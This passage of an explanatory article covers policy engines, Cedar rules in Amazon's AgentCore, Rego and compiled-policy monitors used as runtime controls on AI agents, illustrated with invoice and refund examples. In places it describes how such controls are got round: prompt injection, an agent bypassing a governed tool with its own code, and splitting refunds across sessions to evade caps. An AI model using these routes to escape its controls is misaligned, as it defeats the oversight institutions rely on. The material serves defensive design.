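# Policy engines, entitlements, rules engines and approval gates as runtime controls on institutional AI

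## How checks sit in the path of an action

A runtime control is a check that can stop an action after a person or program has proposed it and before it takes effect. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies have long used such controls on their staff and ordinary software. For example, a payment system refuses a transfer above a clerk's limit, and a prescribing system holds an unusual dose until a pharmacist confirms it. Institutions now put the same controls on AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program, such as "refund charge C2, 49.99 dollars". Because a tool call has to pass through ordinary software before any money moves, an institution can hold it and examine it first.

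Most checks in the path of an action are of four kinds. A policy engine is a program that takes a description of a request and returns a decision based on written rules. Keeping those rules as machine-readable text that an institution's staff can version, test and execute is called policy-as-code. An entitlement is a recorded permission for a person or program to use a given function or see given data. A rules engine applies business conditions, such as limits and eligibility tests, to a transaction. An approval gate is a workflow step that holds an action until a named person or role approves it.

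All four controls are older than language models, and some of the best-documented cases don't involve AI agents, such as the trading limits at Citigroup and the Australian government's welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt. These cases matter for agents because the institutions were relying on the same kinds of check.

### An invoice for £8,200

In an invented example, a firm has ordered twenty shelving units at £410 each, and the supplier emails an invoice for £8,200. An agent in the accounts department reads the invoice and proposes to pay it. Its tool call has six fields: supplier number, bank account, invoice number, amount, currency and a reason code, which the agent has set to "goods received". The call waits at the enforcement point, where software holds an action until it receives a verdict.

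The identity check comes first. The agent presents a secret key issued by the IT department, and the payment system compares it with the department's register. A valid key shows which program is calling, but not whether it should pay anybody. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014, published by the US standards agency NIST) separates this step, called authentication, from authorization, the decision to permit or deny. It also notes that a program always acts on behalf of a person or organisation with authority for the operation, which here is the accounts department.

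Next the system checks for an entitlement, which is a record that this agent may use the "pay invoice" function. The head of accounts requested that permission some months ago, and an administrator entered it. The record names the agent and the function but contains nothing about shelving. Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges over time when nobody removes the old ones.

The call then goes to the policy engine. Finance and security staff have written three rules for agents: pay only approved suppliers, only in sterling, and only on working days. The engine reads the currency from the tool call, where the agent copied it from the supplier's invoice. It reads the supplier's status from a register that the purchasing department maintains, and the date from the system clock. All three conditions hold, so the verdict is to permit the call.

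Inside the accounting system, a rules engine applies the firm's business conditions. It checks the invoice number against the ledger of past payments to catch duplicates. It also checks the amount against what remains of the budget the finance team set for the department, and the bank account against the one purchasing has on file for the supplier. The invoice passes these checks. Another condition sends every payment above £5,000 to a person, a step known as escalation.

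Policy engines and rules engines overlap. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), a standard language for access rules, includes arithmetic so that a policy can add a customer's credit limit to the account balance and compare the sum with the value of a transaction, a calculation typical of a rules engine. In most firms the difference is where the rules are kept and which department maintains them.

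At the approval gate the finance manager opens a screen with the supplier's name, the amount, the budget code, a copy of the invoice and a one-line summary: "20 shelving units, received." The supplier wrote the invoice and the agent wrote the summary. She approves. For larger sums a firm may want two signatures, and OASIS provides for this by letting one request carry several people acting in different capacities. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that approval is best understood as a step that a policy invokes. Somebody has to decide beforehand when to ask for it and what to put in front of the reviewer, and on their account most of the governance happens there. (How closely reviewers look in practice is an empirical matter, on which health-insurance claims and coding agents have supplied evidence.)

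Execution follows. The enforcement point releases the call, and the bank receives an account number and an amount from the firm and moves £8,200.

The last step is the log, which records the tool call, each verdict, the version of the rules, the manager's name and the time, all supplied by the checks. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes adding a digital signature to each entry so that an auditor can detect later tampering. The signature covers the record of the decision, so an entry can have a valid signature even if the agent wrote a false reason code.

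### Enforcement and decision

The enforcement point and the policy engine are separate components for a practical reason. In a large enterprise, according to OASIS, the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments each manage part of the security policy, while mail servers, gateways and remote-access systems enforce it. If staff configure each system by hand, changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and nobody can get a consolidated view of the safeguards in force. A policy engine that reads a common language can make decisions for many enforcement points from one set of rules.

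XACML calls the engine a policy decision point. Staff write the rules at a policy administration point, and Hu and colleagues add that staff should also test the rules there before they go live. When the invoice call arrives, the enforcement point passes it to the context handler, which translates it into a standard form and sends it to the engine. If a rule mentions something absent from the call, such as the supplier's status, the context handler fetches the value from a policy information point, meaning whatever register holds it. The engine evaluates the rules and the decision goes back to the enforcement point, which lets the call through or refuses it.

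In XACML, the verdict can take four values: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (the engine could not reach a result). It may also carry obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must take when it enforces the verdict, such as notifying a manager. If the enforcement point cannot understand and carry out every obligation, it must deny access. When rules disagree, a combining algorithm determines the verdict. Under "deny-overrides", a single Deny overrides any number of Permits, and "permit-overrides" does the reverse. If finance's rules would allow the shelving payment and security's would refuse it, the outcome depends on which algorithm was chosen when the policy was set up.

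Newer systems apply the same arrangement to agents, among them Amazon's AgentCore gateway with its Cedar policy language. Uchibeke, who works for the vendor APort Technologies, describes an unusually explicit version. A hook blocks every tool call until a decision comes back. The algorithm checks that the agent's credential is active, that the credential lists the requested capability, that a policy exists for that capability and that the agent's identity has been sufficiently verified. It then tests the call against each rule. Any failure produces a denial with a reason code. A call that passes goes to a person if the agent's limits require approval, and otherwise it runs. The published reference code did not yet implement the step that sends a call to a person. The median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements, so speed is not a major obstacle to checking every call.

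No language model takes part in the decision, and Uchibeke states as a formal property that the same inputs always yield the same decision. This helps against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads to redirect it. The hidden text may lead the model to request a payment, but the rules still apply to the request. Uchibeke reports a live test that offered attackers a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of their attempts to manipulate the model worked. Under a restrictive policy, a similar group of attackers made 879 attempts and none succeeded. This is a vendor's test of its own product, and zero is roughly what one would expect when the rules forbid what the attackers want. Still, the test fairly demonstrates the strength of such a check, which is that manipulating the agent gains an attacker nothing if the rule depends only on an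 amount and a limit.

### Complete mediation and the Clark-Wilson model

The design of these paths follows principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The most important one here is complete mediation, which requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". For the accounts department, this means that no payment may reach the bank except through the enforcement point. If the agent also holds a login for the bank's website, it could make payments there without passing any of the four checks, however well they work. Kaptein and colleagues describe a form of this problem specific to agents that can run code. Such an agent could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the email tool that the institution governs. Uchibeke's guarantees likewise assume that the software running the agent calls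 the hook every time.

Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access that no rule allows. Uchibeke's design accordingly denies the tool call when the authorization service is down, though operators may switch this off during development. Saltzer and Schroeder also describe an early form of the approval gate, which they call a "prescript". It is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, intended to allow human judgment about whether the access is needed.

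These ideas mostly concern who may access what. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper that focused on integrity instead. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that security research had favoured the confidentiality needed by the defence establishment at the expense of the integrity needed by commerce. Their policy, now known as the Clark-Wilson model, is based on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

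A well-formed transaction changes data only through a fixed procedure that keeps the records consistent. The agent in the example cannot edit the supplier's balance directly. It has to call the payment function, which reduces the firm's cash and its debt to the supplier together, so the books still balance. Separation of duties means that no one person can carry out a whole process alone. The teaching text *Commercial Security* uses the example of a stockroom, where the person who enters new stock into the system should not also check stock out, since that person could adjust both entries to hide a theft. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, described a general mechanism for enforcing this in software and stressed how closely it resembled the controls in paper-based systems.

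The two halves of the model protect against different things. Well-formed transactions keep the records consistent with one another, but a payment for shelving that does not exist can be well formed, and the books will still balance. People have to check the records against what is in the stockroom, and separation of duties makes it harder for one of them to lie about what is there.

### The same invoice without the goods

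The basis of a decision is the facts, evidence, inference and purpose it rests on. It is distinct from permission to carry out the decision, so an agent can have full permission to make a payment without an adequate basis for it. For the £8,200 payment, the facts are that the firm ordered twenty units at £410 and that twenty units arrived. The evidence is whatever documents bear on those facts. The inference from this evidence is that the firm owes this supplier this sum, and the purpose is to settle a debt for goods the firm wanted.

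In a second case, the supplier never sent the shelving, but the invoice is identical, including the line "delivered in full". The agent relies on that line and again puts "goods received" in the reason code. It need not be malicious or under attack to make this mistake. The key is valid, the entitlement is in place, the supplier is on the approved list and the budget has room. The finance manager sees the same screen as before, and the firm pays £8,200 for shelving it never received.

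A check's verdict depends only on what the check reads, including the date, the budget and the state of the ledger. If two cases give it the same inputs, they get the same verdict, even if they differ in other ways. Stricter rules over the same inputs can't distinguish them either. If the firm lowered the agent's limit to £8,000, the check would refuse the honest invoice along with the false one.

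A check cannot distinguish an honest invoice from a false one when both produce the same inputs, even if its answers vary. Some checks use a language model as a classifier and do not always return the same answer, but both invoices still have the same chance of approval. The finance manager might also approve one payment and reject the other, but unless she has information beyond what is on the screen, her choice cannot depend on whether the shelving arrived. Unlike the engines as configured, she can phone the warehouse and get a new input.

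Kaptein and colleagues propose a broader remedy, in which the policy takes the agent's whole path up to the proposed action as input. This is effective against some harms. Reading a customer database and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may leak data, and an access check that ignores history cannot tell the difference. For the invoice, a record of the path could show that the agent never opened a delivery note before proposing to pay, which would be a good reason to stop. It would not show whether the goods came, because the policy is still a function of its inputs, even though it now has more of them.

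Uchibeke concedes that the system does not defend against content-level attacks or against actions within an agent's authorised scope that have unintended side effects. The paper's sample refund policy, for example, requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, but its rule for the reason code checks only whether the code is on a list of allowed codes, not whether the reason is true.

### A record from someone else

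Accounts departments have long used the three-way match to catch problems like the missing shelving. Before paying, they compare the invoice with the purchase order, which the firm's own buyer wrote, and with a goods receipt, which a warehouse clerk wrote after counting the delivery. Suppose the invented firm adds this comparison to its rules engine. The table shows the inputs for the two cases.

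| Input | Who supplied it | Goods arrived | Goods never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's key | IT department | Valid | Valid |
| Permission to pay invoices | Head of accounts, through an administrator | Present | Present |
| Supplier status and bank account on file | Purchasing department | Approved; account matches | Approved; account matches |
| Amount | Supplier, copied by the agent | £8,200 | £8,200 |
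| Reason code | Agent, relying on the supplier | Goods received | Goods received |
| Purchase order | Buyer | 20 units at £410 | 20 units at £410 |
| Goods receipt | Warehouse clerk | 20 units | No record |

Only the last row differs, but that is enough for the rules engine to pay the honest invoice and hold the other. The rule simply compares quantities. The improvement comes from the clerk, who could see the goods and recorded the quantity without relying on the supplier or the agent, so part of the basis for payment can now be tested.

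Checking the invoice against the purchase order would catch an invoice for thirty units, or for twenty at £500, but it would not distinguish the two cases. The order is also some evidence of purpose, since a buyer at the firm wanted the shelving enough to order it. But no document in the match shows whether the firm had any use for twenty more units.

How much the match proves depends on how independent its records are. If a clerk signs for boxes without opening them, the receipt shows only that boxes arrived. If the agent can write to the table of goods receipts, perhaps because somebody wanted it to fill in missing entries, it can create the record that is supposed to test its claim. Separation of duties is then lost, even though every person and program stays within their permissions. Hu and colleagues describe a system that stores, alongside each value, who vouches for it, how fresh it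 is and how often somebody validates it, so that rules can take these into account. That helps with a stale register or a careless source, but less with purchases that deliver nothing that can be counted. If the £8,200 had been for a consultant's advice, the nearest thing to a goods receipt would be a statement from the manager who commissioned the work, who may also be the person at the approval gate.

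## Amazon's AgentCore gateway and the Cedar policy language

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of this arrangement for AI agents as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Agents reach their tools through a gateway, which is the enforcement point. Staff write the policy engine's rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed.

The gateway runs outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model may invent a harmful action and is vulnerable to prompt injection, so it can't be relied on to enforce its own limits. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust, but they are hard to audit once there are many tools. When staff attach a policy engine to a gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. It also hides from the agent any tool that the current rules would always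 refuse. These controls cover only traffic that goes through the gateway, so the customer is responsible for making sure that all tool calls go through it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview of the policy feature on 2 December 2025, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) followed on 3 March 2026. AWS's own figure for use, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, is over 2 million downloads of the AgentCore development kit in five months. This is a poor guide to how many institutions enforce policies through AgentCore, because it covers the whole kit and predates general availability of the policy feature. The customers in the same post describe other parts of AgentCore.

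### The four parts of a request

Cedar evaluates requests that have four parts. The principal is the entity making the request, the action is the operation requested, the resource is what the operation would act on, and the context is a record of further details.

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent for customer service, and the agent proposes to refund charge C2, 49.99 dollars. Its tool call names the refund tool and supplies four arguments: the charge number, the amount in cents, the payment method and a reason. The gateway also receives a login token from the retailer's identity system, which contains a user ID and a role. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway turns such a pair into a Cedar request. The user ID becomes the principal, and the role becomes a tag on it. The name of the tool becomes the action. The gateway itself is the resource, and the arguments go into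 the context under the name `context.input`. (Whether the payment system behind the gateway also learns who the user is depends on a separate set of entitlements.)

Under AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource in an AgentCore policy has to be a gateway, and policy authors cannot define other kinds of object. Charge C2 is therefore just a piece of text among the arguments, and a rule cannot look up its date, its customer or whether the goods arrived. Cedar itself is more flexible. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the developers' paper on the language's design, uses the example of a to-do-list application. The resource there is a particular list, and a rule can compare the user with the owner that the application recorded when somebody created the list.

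The same page lists the tool's arguments as the only context a policy can read, although policies on other AWS pages also use the time from the system clock.

### A refund policy and three requests

The retailer wants the agent to refund up to $200 for damaged or undelivered goods, but never to refund a purchase made with a gift card, which a separate team handles. In Cedar, with the gateway's identifier shortened, the policy might read:

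```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 20000 &&
  ["damaged", "not_delivered"].contains(context.input.reason)
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
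  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.paymentMethod == "gift_card"
};
```

According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine evaluates every rule that applies to a request and allows the request if and only if it satisfies at least one permit rule and no forbid rules. The engine therefore refuses requests by default, and one satisfied forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules.

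Three requests arrive from a user whose token contains the role "refund-agent".

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge C1, $350.00, card, "damaged" | Not satisfied: over $200 | Not satisfied | Deny |
| Charge C3, $80.00, gift card, "damaged" | Satisfied | Satisfied | Deny |
| Charge C2, $49.99, card, "not_delivered" | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Allow |

The engine refuses the $350 refund because nothing permits it, and the gift-card refund because the forbid rule overrides the permit. It allows the refund of C2, although the courier delivered that parcel on Tuesday and the customer signed for it. The customer told the agent that the parcel never came, and the agent entered "not_delivered" as the reason in the call. The engine evaluated the rules correctly, but the rules, like Uchibeke's sample refund policy, test only whether the reason is on the list.

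Unlike XACML, Cedar has only one method for combining conflicting rules, and the order of the rules does not affect the result. Cutler and colleagues designed the language without general loops or side effects, so evaluating one rule cannot change the result of another. In a large firm, the security department can therefore add a forbid rule knowing that no permit rule, older or newer, will cancel it.

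### Values that the agent supplies

The role in the refund policy comes from the login token, so the model cannot invent or alter it, as AWS points out. The other values come from the tool call, which the model wrote. AWS says the policy restricts those arguments to allowed values, so the engine always rejects an unexpected one. How much protection this gives depends on what the tool does with the argument.

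The $200 limit works well even though the agent supplies the amount, because the tool pays whatever amount is in the call. Checking an argument like this, which determines what the tool does, therefore checks the action itself. If the agent writes 20000 cents when it means 35000, the customer receives $200.

The reason given for the refund is different because it describes something that has already happened. The tool may only log it, and the same amount of money moves whether or not it is correct. The payment method is also a description, which makes the forbid rule weaker than it looks. If charge C3 was a gift-card purchase and the agent writes "card", the forbid rule does not apply and the refund goes through. The agent might do this just by misreading an order page.

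One of AWS's own examples has the same weakness. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it checks this by comparing the date in the tool call with the system clock. Although the clock is independent of the agent, the agent supplies the order date. If it enters the date of the customer's latest order in a refund request for an older one, the engine counts from the wrong date and may fail to block a refund that is past the limit.

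### Validation and analysis of policies

Before a policy takes effect, the service validates it against a schema that describes the tools and their arguments. AWS generates this schema from the gateway's list of tools. Validation catches misspelled argument names and comparisons between text and numbers.

If a policy produces one of these errors at runtime, Cedar ignores that policy, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring a faulty forbid rule removes a prohibition, whereas ignoring a faulty permit rule can only make the system stricter. For example, if the gift-card rule tried to read a payment method that the agent had left out, the rule would fail and Cedar would decide the request using only the permit rule.

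Cedar's validator therefore requires a rule to check that an optional argument is present before reading it. This prevents the error, but a forbid rule that first checks for a payment method doesn't apply to a request without one, and so can't block it. The retailer can block such requests by making the argument mandatory, or by having the permit rule require a payment method from an approved list.

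Validation also can't catch an incorrect text value. Suppose the forbid rule contained "giftcard" while the refund tool used "gift_card". Both are text, so the rule would pass validation but never block anything.

Another tool, Cedar Analysis, examines what a policy permits by translating it into logical formulas and giving them to a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values can make a formula true. AWS describes a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer can be both, so the analysis reports that the rule permits nothing. It also catches a rule that applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. Across a set of rules, it can find a permit for gold customers' refunds under $100 that has no effect because a broader forbid rule overrides it.

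Comparing two versions of a policy is probably the most useful function for an institution that changes its rules often. In AWS's example, a firm blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Somebody then edits the exception so that it applies only to orders over 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy blocked, now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a tightening. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive". Cutler and colleagues' version of this comparison can also produce a specific request that the two policies decide differently, which a reviewer can check by hand. In their tests, translating and solving such a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

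### What Cedar's developers have proved

Some of Cedar's guarantees are backed by mathematical proof, which is unusually strong support for commercial software. Cutler and colleagues modeled the language in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a proof. They proved that Cedar refuses any request that satisfies a forbid rule or satisfies no permit rule. They also proved that slicing, a shortcut in which the engine skips irrelevant rules, never skips a rule the request would have satisfied. Lastly, they proved that a policy that passes validation will not fail on a mismatched type or a missing attribute, provided that the data fit the schema and the objects the policy refers to exist.

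These proofs cover the model, but customers use a separate engine written in Rust. To check that the two agree, the developers run randomly generated policies, data and requests through both and compare the results. This testing found nearly two dozen bugs, and work on the proofs found several more. In 2024, the translation into formulas that Cedar Analysis relies on had a proof on paper, and the team was still working on one that Lean could check.

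All of these results would still hold if the retailer had typed 20000000 instead of 20000 and allowed refunds of up to $200,000. The Lean proofs are guarantees about the engine, which will apply whatever rules it has. Validation checks whether the policy is well formed, and analysis shows what it permits. AWS writes that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". Analysis can provide certainty about which requests a policy allows, but people who know the retailer's refund rules have to judge whether those are the requests it meant to allow.

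In AWS's documentation, *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but its code uses the condition `amount < 500`. The engine would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. The code is valid and free of contradictions, and the engine would apply it exactly as written.

### Drafting rules in plain language and trying them out

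An administrator can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft the Cedar policy. According to AWS, the service then validates the draft against the schema and runs Cedar Analysis on it, and any problems found guide corrections. The engine that later applies the policy does not use a language model.

The checks on a draft catch rules that permit everything, permit nothing or refer to tools that don't exist. They would not catch the $500 slip, since the solver never sees the English sentence. AWS reports that the loop "significantly improves" accuracy but gives no figures in that post. (Researchers have separately tested Cedar rules generated from a hospital's written policy.)

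When staff attach policies to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set, and the operation fails if it finds logical errors. Staff can get around this with the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, which appears in a policy-creation command in AWS's documentation.

Staff can then test a policy on live traffic without enforcing it, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains. They can apply this log-only mode to a single policy or to the entire engine. When a single policy is in log-only mode, the engine evaluates it alongside the active policies and records the result, but only the active policies affect whether a request is allowed. When the entire engine is in log-only mode, the gateway blocks nothing, even if individual policies are marked active. An institution that confuses the two settings could log refusals without enforcing any of them.

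The main measurement is the number of "decision flips", which are requests on which the new rule would have changed the verdict. If the retailer plans to lower its limit from $200 to $100 by adding a forbid rule, the count shows how many of this week's refunds the change would have stopped. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. The count helps avoid disruption, but it only compares verdicts. The false claim about C2 would produce no flip because both the old and new rules allow a refund of $49.99.

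Log-only mode can also help in choosing thresholds for guardrails, which are classifiers that score text for violent content or signs of an attack. A rule can refuse a call when the score exceeds a threshold. AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks and comparing them with examples that people have labelled as harmful or benign before choosing the threshold. The scores give a rule information about content that an ordinary rule lacks, but the classifier can be wrong even though the rule applies the threshold exactly.

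### Open Policy Agent and Rego

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine that predates Cedar and whose rules are written in a language called Rego. Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, compare it with Rego in detail. Their judgements on readability therefore deserve some caution, but their timings are easier to check because they published the code and data.

Rego can express more than Cedar. Policy writers can define their own ways of combining evidence, their own hierarchies and recursive searches through data. Rego has no built-in concept of "allow" or "deny", so each institution has to choose how to represent a verdict. This freedom may be useful to a firm with complicated conditions, but a newcomer to a policy must first work out its writer's conventions, and evaluation time is harder to predict.

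Rego's greater expressiveness also makes its policies harder to analyze. Rego builds on Datalog, a logic programming language, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. It would therefore be difficult to build a tool that compares any two Rego policies as completely as Cedar Analysis compares Cedar policies. Cedar's designers gave up expressive power partly to make this comparison possible. Rego also has a validator, but that validator has not been proved sound.

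Cutler and colleagues measured Cedar as 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego across three sample applications. In one, modelled on a shared document drive, Rego's median time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds as the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders grew from 5 to 50 each, while Cedar's rose from 4 to 5 microseconds. All three applications depend on nested memberships, such as groups within groups, which Cedar, unlike Rego, handles natively. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the memberships beforehand. The gap may not matter much for agents, since even 676 microseconds is less than a thousandth of a second.

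The two systems also differ in their access to outside data. Cedar cannot perform input or output, so the application has to collect the facts the rules need before it requests a verdict. Open Policy Agent can also use facts supplied in the request, which is how the Rego rules in the comparison read group memberships. It can also keep a copy of outside data alongside its rules, and Rego has a built-in function, `http.send`, that queries another service during evaluation. A Rego rule could therefore query the courier's system about the parcel for C2. The verdict would then depend on whether that system was available and correct at that moment, so two identical tool calls a minute apart could get different verdicts.

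### Outside facts and earlier calls

Standard Cedar policies are stateless, so the engine evaluates only the current request. Suppose an agent refunds $190 to the same customer five times in an afternoon. Each request is under the policy's limit per refund, so the engine allows all five, and the customer receives $950. Capping total refunds would require a running total, which no single request contains.

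One remedy is for the software around the engine to keep count and put the result into the request. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* documents a Cedar check for the Strands agent-development kit that works this way. The context includes the tool's arguments, the hour, the user's role and the number of calls so far, so a rule can, for example, refuse the sixth call. The engine is still stateless and relies on the surrounding software to count correctly.

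AgentCore customers can write an interceptor, a small program that runs before or after each tool call. HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the gateway runs the request interceptor before evaluating the Cedar policy, so the interceptor can add information for the policy to use. The retailer could write one that looks up C2 in the courier's records and inserts a field called "delivered". Because AgentCore's schema comes from the tool's declared arguments, the refund tool would probably have to declare that field. The agent could then try to fill it in, so the interceptor must overwrite any value already there. Cedar's proofs and analysis don't cover the interceptor's code, which the retailer has to test like any other program.

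By August 2026 AWS had also added temporal policies, which use the history of a session. Staff write them in Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar. The engine records the calls in a session and the tools' responses, and a rule can count earlier calls, add up amounts or require that a particular event came first. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that is allowed only if, within the past hour, an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and the same number of shares.

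The retailer could therefore write a rule that permits a refund for non-delivery only if the agent had queried the courier's system about the same charge within the past hour and received the answer "not delivered". The agent cannot change the courier's answer by writing a different reason. With this condition, the engine would refuse the refund of C2. The retailer would have to add the condition to its existing permit rule, because if it wrote a second permit rule instead, the first would still allow the refund.

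The caller chooses the session's identifier, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. An agent could therefore avoid a per-session cap on total refunds by making each of its five $190 refunds in a separate session. Opening a new session would not avoid the delivery condition, because the new session would contain no courier response and the engine would refuse the refund. No temporal condition can look back more than 24 hours, so a monthly refund budget needs some other mechanism.

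Agents often issue several calls at once, and InfoQ (2026) notes that a policy which works when calls arrive in sequence may fail when they overlap. AWS therefore tells developers to wait for the earlier response before sending a call that depends on it. Temporal conditions also don't support the automated analysis available for standard Cedar policies, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. If somebody at the retailer accidentally weakened the delivery condition while editing it, Cedar Analysis could not compare the two versions. Staff would have to find the mistake through tests, log-only trials or reading the rule themselves.

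## Tests of written policies turned into enforced rules

Institutions mostly write their policies in prose for staff to read, so somebody has to translate them into rules before a policy engine can apply them. Several research groups have used language models to do this and measured what the resulting rules did. The most detailed measurements come from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, a preprint from the company Corners. NOMOS compiles a written policy into rules and enforces them with a small policy engine that does not use a language model. Corners has not released the software, but it has published the rules it enforced and the checker it used to count violations.

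The tests used two public benchmarks. Tau-squared-bench simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer. One language model plays the customer and another is the agent, which has to follow the benchmark's written policy. The score depends mainly on whether the company's database ends in the right state. AgentDojo tests prompt injection against agents doing ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging.

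### From a clause to a rule

The compiler works in four passes. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and records the section each came from. EXTRACT, the only pass that uses a language model, generates candidate rules for each clause. RESOLVE compares the candidates with the list of available tools and repairs or rejects those that cannot work. MATERIALIZE writes out the remaining rules, each with its source clause, and a report of every repair and rejection.

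Each rule specifies a condition and the tools to which the rule applies. A "forbidden" rule blocks calls to those tools while the condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks them until it holds. For example, EXTRACT turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" in the airline's policy into a forbidden rule that blocks the tool that changes flights when the reservation is in basic economy.

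The type of rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. A precondition blocks the call if the engine has no record of the customer's consent, but the basic-economy rule lets the change through if there is no record of the cabin, much as Cedar ignores a forbid rule that produces an error. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about consent and authorization.

The language model can choose conditions only from a fixed vocabulary of 34 entries across three customer-service domains, and people wrote the code that evaluates each entry. The model's output specifies only when to block, and the compiler works out the type of rule from that. In an earlier version that gave the model more freedom, some rules were inverted and blocked the case the policy allowed. Because the model's output varies, EXTRACT runs five times and the compiler keeps only what a majority of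 the runs produced.

### Facts from tools and customers

The engine takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, and ignores anything the agent asserts. If hidden text in an email claims that the customer has approved a transfer, the agent may accept and repeat the claim, but the engine finds no approval in the customer's messages and the precondition still blocks the call. The refund policy in the AgentCore example lacked this protection because the agent itself supplied the reason for the refund.

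Each approval covers one attempted change. In one airline run, the customer agreed to a booking, the call failed on a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking again. The engine blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness, arguing that an agent that retries on its own can drift far from what the customer agreed to.

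Restricting the sources keeps out facts that the agent invents, but the customer can still supply false ones. Under the airline's policy, a customer with travel insurance may cancel for a reason that the insurance covers, such as illness. The airline's database can confirm the insurance, but the illness is usually known only from what the customer writes, so an insured customer could satisfy the rule by falsely claiming to be ill.

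### Rules that could not work

Over five runs, the model produced 79 candidate rules from the airline policy, of which 10 were kept, and 53 from the retail policy, of which 5 were kept. Most of the rest were duplicates, since repeated runs over the same clauses tend to produce the same rules. The defect rate, which was 36.7% for the airline policy and 13.2% for the retail policy, is a better measure of the translation.

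| Outcome for candidate rules | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demanded consent for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Set a condition that nothing in the domain could satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covered every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| **Total with a defect** | **29** | **7** |
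| Lacked a majority across the five runs | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicated another candidate | 42 | 45 |
| **Enforced** | **10** | **5** |

(The rows overlap a little, because RESOLVE repaired some defective candidates and kept them.)

The login rule is the clearest example. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by finding their user ID, either from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look up the ID, so the agent could never have served anyone. A clerk would know that the lookup is part of authentication. RESOLVE catches the mistake by comparing the tools that the rule guards with the tools that can satisfy its condition, and it removes the guard from any tool in both groups.

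Yu and colleagues also froze a separate pool of candidates and compiled it without these checks. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could not function. A larger model did not solve the problem. When a frontier model extracted the airline rules, one rule would have refused every call because it required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, and the airline domain has no authentication tool.

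RESOLVE checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it misses those that arise between rules. If two rules each block the tool the other needs, the engine will load both without reporting an error.

### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

A compiled rule can run without error and still misstate the written policy. A telecom policy used during development required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while an overdue bill was outstanding, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent with no engine. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

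Replay helps only if the recordings contain the right cases. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, encountered this limit with FORGE, a monitor whose rules are written in Datalog, the logic language that Rego also builds on. They had a language model translate the tau-squared-bench airline policy five times. They revised each translation until it agreed with a model acting as judge on every decision in a set of recorded runs, except for disagreements they attributed to the judge. They then tested the five translations on three new tasks, in a total of 75 trials.

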